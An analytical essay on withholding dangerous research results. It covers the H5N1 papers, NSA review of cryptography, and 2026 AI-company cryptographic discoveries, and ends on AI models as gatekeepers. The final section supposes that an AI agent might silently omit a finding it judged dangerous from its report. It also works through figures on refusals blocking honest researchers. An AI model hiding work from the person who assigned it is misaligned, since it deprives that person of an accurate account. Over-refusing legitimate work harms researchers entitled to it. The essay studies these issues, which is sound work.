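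The reader thought this was just the ordinary duty to keep a confidence. Another participant replied that people treat a friend's secret and a dangerous result differently. A friend's secret is sensitive because the friend minds others knowing it, so it is clearly hers to control. A dangerous result is supposed to be sensitive because of facts about the world, so someone who disagrees about those facts may feel free to talk. Stating the rule explicitly might prevent that misunderstanding.

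The author admitted that the escape clause has its own weakness. Someone who has heard a secret may drift towards research that leads back to it, then sincerely believe that he found it alone. Someone worried about this could keep dated, sealed notes of what he already knew. But few people would take that trouble over a conversation, and a colleague might reasonably prefer not to hear the secret if it would make his later work suspect.

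### A board that changed its mind

In late 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an outside panel of experts that advises the US government, considered the disputed papers on H5N1 bird flu from Ron Fouchier's laboratory and another group. In December it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had no power to enforce this, but the journals held the papers back.

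The board wanted scientists and health officials with a good reason to receive the missing details privately. Nobody managed to set up a system for this, which would have required choosing recipients in many countries and making sure that none of them passed the details on. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed among themselves to stop such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists and including the leaders of both teams, favoured full publication after a delay.

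In March the board looked at revised versions of the papers and heard new information, some of it classified. Fouchier had also made clear that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board now voted unanimously for publishing the other team's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

The reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong. By March the board had different evidence, and the option it had preferred in December had turned out not to exist. The board could still change its mind because it had begun by withholding the details, whereas if it had approved publication in December, it could have done nothing about any doubts it had in March.

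The episode shows how much a committee depends on the people who brief it. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained afterwards that officials had designed the March meeting to produce the result it did. The World Health Organization's meeting had plenty of experts, but many had a professional interest in being allowed to continue the research. No single committee made the final decision, since the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad.

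### How cryptographers and the NSA settled on voluntary review

Cryptographers had a similar dispute with their government in the 1970s, and ended it by leaving the decision to the author. University researchers had begun to publish encryption methods that the NSA might be unable to break. In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the engineering society that printed many of these papers, warning that its authors might be violating weapons export laws. Meyer turned out to work for the NSA, which said he had acted on his own.

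Martin Hellman, the Stanford cryptographer whose work was at the centre of the dispute, presented two papers for his students that autumn because the university's lawyer thought the students would be more vulnerable than Hellman if the government prosecuted. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on a device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. Justice Department lawyers concluded the same year that using the export rules to censor private researchers' ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional.

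The NSA had a genuine worry but doubtful legal power to act on it, so its director, Bobby Inman, tried negotiation. In 1981, a study group of academics and NSA representatives recommended voluntary review. Authors could send their manuscripts to the agency before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. An advisory committee would consider disagreements, but authors could publish regardless of its decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would harm the field.

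This arrangement gave the agency an early look at new work and gave researchers someone to consult when they were unsure about publishing. It did not remove the unilateralist's curse, since any author, or anyone else with a copy, could ignore the agency and publish. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. Somebody who had reviewed the paper then gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who thought the secrecy was unjustified and posted the paper on the internet.

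A voluntary system therefore works only as long as nearly everyone thinks the reviewer's requests are reasonable. That puts some pressure on the reviewer to make few requests and explain them. The system is weakest when a danger is severe but secret, because the reviewer can't tell people why they should comply.

### Two discoveries, disclosed differently

In 2026 AI companies dealt with the same agency over discoveries of their own. At first they followed the custom of the field. Anthropic shared advance copies of the attacks it published that July with the government and industry partners, and asked academics to check them. In June, according to CyberScoop, the company had told the designers of HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, about its attack.

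Anthropic's next set of results concerned lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. It showed the results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. By then the cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reported the group's formation on 29 November. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity, and CIRG describes its job as advising on how to disclose a break, tell those affected and plan for resilience.

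On the day of publication, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that, against the current standards, the new attack would need vastly more computation than the best known attacks. It also expected others to improve the attack, and asked whether the improvements would ever make it practical. Readers had the papers and could judge for themselves. The restriction was brief, involved a small circle of reviewers, and ended in full disclosure.

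The companies treated the other discovery differently. In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had separately found lay in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", and that they had promptly reported them to the US government. The weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. Both companies were moving the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

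Some details have come out anyway. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the discoveries involve a serious attack, requiring no quantum computer, on a form of elliptic curve cryptography. One of the newspaper's sources thought the attack affected only a weaker version, and the newspaper could not establish how severe the weakness was. The companies have not confirmed which systems are affected.

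### Whether OpenAI's discovery was independent

The companies used the word "separately", which *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) changed to "independently". The New York Times gave a somewhat different account, in which Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI "largely replicated" it in November. OpenAI's researchers might have reached the same result without knowing about Anthropic's, or they might have set out to reproduce something they had heard of. Neither the companies' account nor the newspaper's shows which happened.

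What OpenAI already knew affects how long anyone can expect the secret to last. If it knew nothing, two of the few companies able to make such a discovery made it independently about a month apart, and a third could soon follow. That would be far faster than the rates of rediscovery measured for software flaws. If OpenAI knew that a weakness existed, or roughly where to look, its success is weaker evidence of how soon someone without that help would find it.

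The second possibility is only slightly reassuring, though. Since December everyone has known that a weakness exists, and outsiders have made several well-informed guesses about where it is. A laboratory in another country that starts looking now has at least part of the help that OpenAI might have had in November.

### The pause and the proposed rules

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave further work to small teams that would coordinate closely with it.

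The NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography, the agency would get a "first look" at any significant code-breaking result, and companies would limit customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not determine whether the government meant the rules to become formal requirements, or who would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for employees doing sensitive government work, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

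One US official told The New York Times that the NSA thought it lacked the power to make such rules compulsory. The agency was in much the same position in 1978, but this time it was dealing with three companies instead of a scattered profession, and all three agreed to stop. A professor who ignored an NSA request in 1981 risked little, but a large company has many other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, so it is hard to say how voluntary the pause was.

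OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that code-breaking was a huge national security issue and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". A good argument for his view is that a government knows more than a company does about what its adversaries have already collected. According to the same newspaper report, officials fear that China could use enormous computing resources to find the weakness, then read encrypted data it has stolen over about the past 15 years.

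That fear is a stronger reason for secrecy than the danger to future messages. Companies can protect future messages by changing their cryptography, but nobody can protect data that a spy has already copied. Publishing the attack would expose that data at once. Each year of delay makes some of it less valuable, as people change their passwords and military plans go out of date. So the government could be right to withhold the method even after most of the internet has moved to the new standards.

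Letting one agency decide also removes the unilateralist's curse among the companies. If three companies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly publishing the attack, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will. If they all follow an agency that is no better at judging than they are, the chance is 10 percent. But when the agency wrongly decides to keep something secret, all three companies keep it secret. The agency also has no control over laboratories in other countries.

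### The complaints of those left out

Researchers at the companies were unhappy about the pause, according to Reuters' sources. One of them said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate holds for cryptography, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead in a subject that had suddenly become important. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to share some of the frustration. Their joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

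Cryptographers who aren't American have a worse complaint. The other source said that the government might classify some of these cryptographers' own work so that they could no longer read it. American AI companies employ foreign experts, and would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict key research to American staff. A foreign researcher excluded this way shouldn't conclude that her colleagues distrust her, because the rule depends on her citizenship. She might still reasonably feel that her government-approved colleagues had taken her work from her.

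Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argued that the proposed rules would leave Americans more exposed because fewer people would look for weaknesses. He recalled the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993. Government agencies would have held keys to every chip, which they were meant to use only with authorisation. Matt Blaze, an outside computer scientist without a clearance, found a serious flaw in the safeguards that officials were relying on, and the government eventually gave up the plan.

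Soghoian thought the ban would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. He told Reuters that the United States could not "maintain a monopoly over math". He also wondered whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses before the companies found them, a question only people with access to classified information could answer. He thought the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, should be its public voice. NIST's only statement that week named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the withheld findings.

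The vague announcements also confused people who had to act on them. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA had issued new guidance telling operators of sensitive government networks to remove several widely used encryption methods, without saying whether anyone had broken them. Readers could not tell whether the warning referred to the lattice papers Anthropic had published two days earlier.

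Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cleared up that point the next day. But he had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and Martin reported that Whitehouse referred to the NSA any questions about who had made it and why the details were secret. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while the shares of cybersecurity firms rose. By Saturday, Caputo and colleagues reported, an American official was reassuring people that they didn't need to hoard food. Soghoian worried that a panicked rush to replace encryption would be expensive and could take important systems down.

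The companies could have avoided much of this confusion without revealing the method. A sentence on 2 December stating that the discoveries had nothing to do with the lattice papers would have helped defenders and revealed almost nothing to an attacker. The companies included such a sentence three days later. People deciding on a restriction tend to focus on what an adversary could learn from each detail, and may not notice how much their own side needs it.

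### What the NSA stands to gain

The NSA is probably better qualified than anyone to judge an attack on encryption, but its job also includes breaking codes. If it saw every important result first, it could exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. It may not plan to do that, and its call for everyone to change their cryptography quickly suggests that it wants this weakness gone. But outsiders remember that the agency almost certainly put a back door in one public standard, and they can't check its reasons this time either.

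The companies sell AI models, and announcing that their unreleased ones are powerful enough to alarm the government may be good for business. A university cryptographer would gain fame by publishing the attack. Everyone who understands the result well enough to judge it has some interest in the decision, so it would be better to include people whose interests conflict than to search for someone who has none.

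CIRG could supply some of them. Anthropic had already trusted several of its members with the lattice results for two weeks. A few of them could examine the withheld attack and report publicly on whether the secrecy was justified, without describing the method.

The NSA's proposed clearances would make this harder. The group includes cryptographers at universities in Singapore, Switzerland, France and Germany. A rule that let only cleared Americans see the result could exclude the reviewers people abroad would find most convincing. The agency would then be asking people in other countries to replace their encryption on the word of Americans alone.

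### AI models as gatekeepers

Researchers increasingly use AI to look for weaknesses, so the people who set a model's limits also decide what its users can find out. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These would cover both the models they sell and those their own staff use. A model may therefore refuse a cryptographer's request to test a cipher, even though no committee has considered her work and nobody knows yet whether the cipher has a weakness.

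Such a safeguard has to treat people alike when it can't tell them apart. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to look for flaws in a cipher, and 10 of them are attackers. If the model refuses 90 percent of the attackers and 20 percent of the others, it stops 9 attackers and 198 honest researchers. That could be worthwhile if a single successful attack would be disastrous, especially if the company gives vetted researchers another way to get access. But researchers without a well-known employer to vouch for them are the most likely to lose out.

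If ten researchers rely on one widely used model, its developer's mistake affects them all, whereas ten people judging for themselves would probably disagree. The curse also applies to developers, because an attacker can try every model on the market and needs only one of them to help. The attacker can also download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards.

A researcher who is refused information at least knows that she has reached a limit, so she can complain or ask for access. That may change as AI agents do more research with little supervision. An agent that judged a finding too dangerous could leave it out of its report without telling the researcher who had set the task. She would discover the omission only if she had some reason to check the full record of the agent's work.
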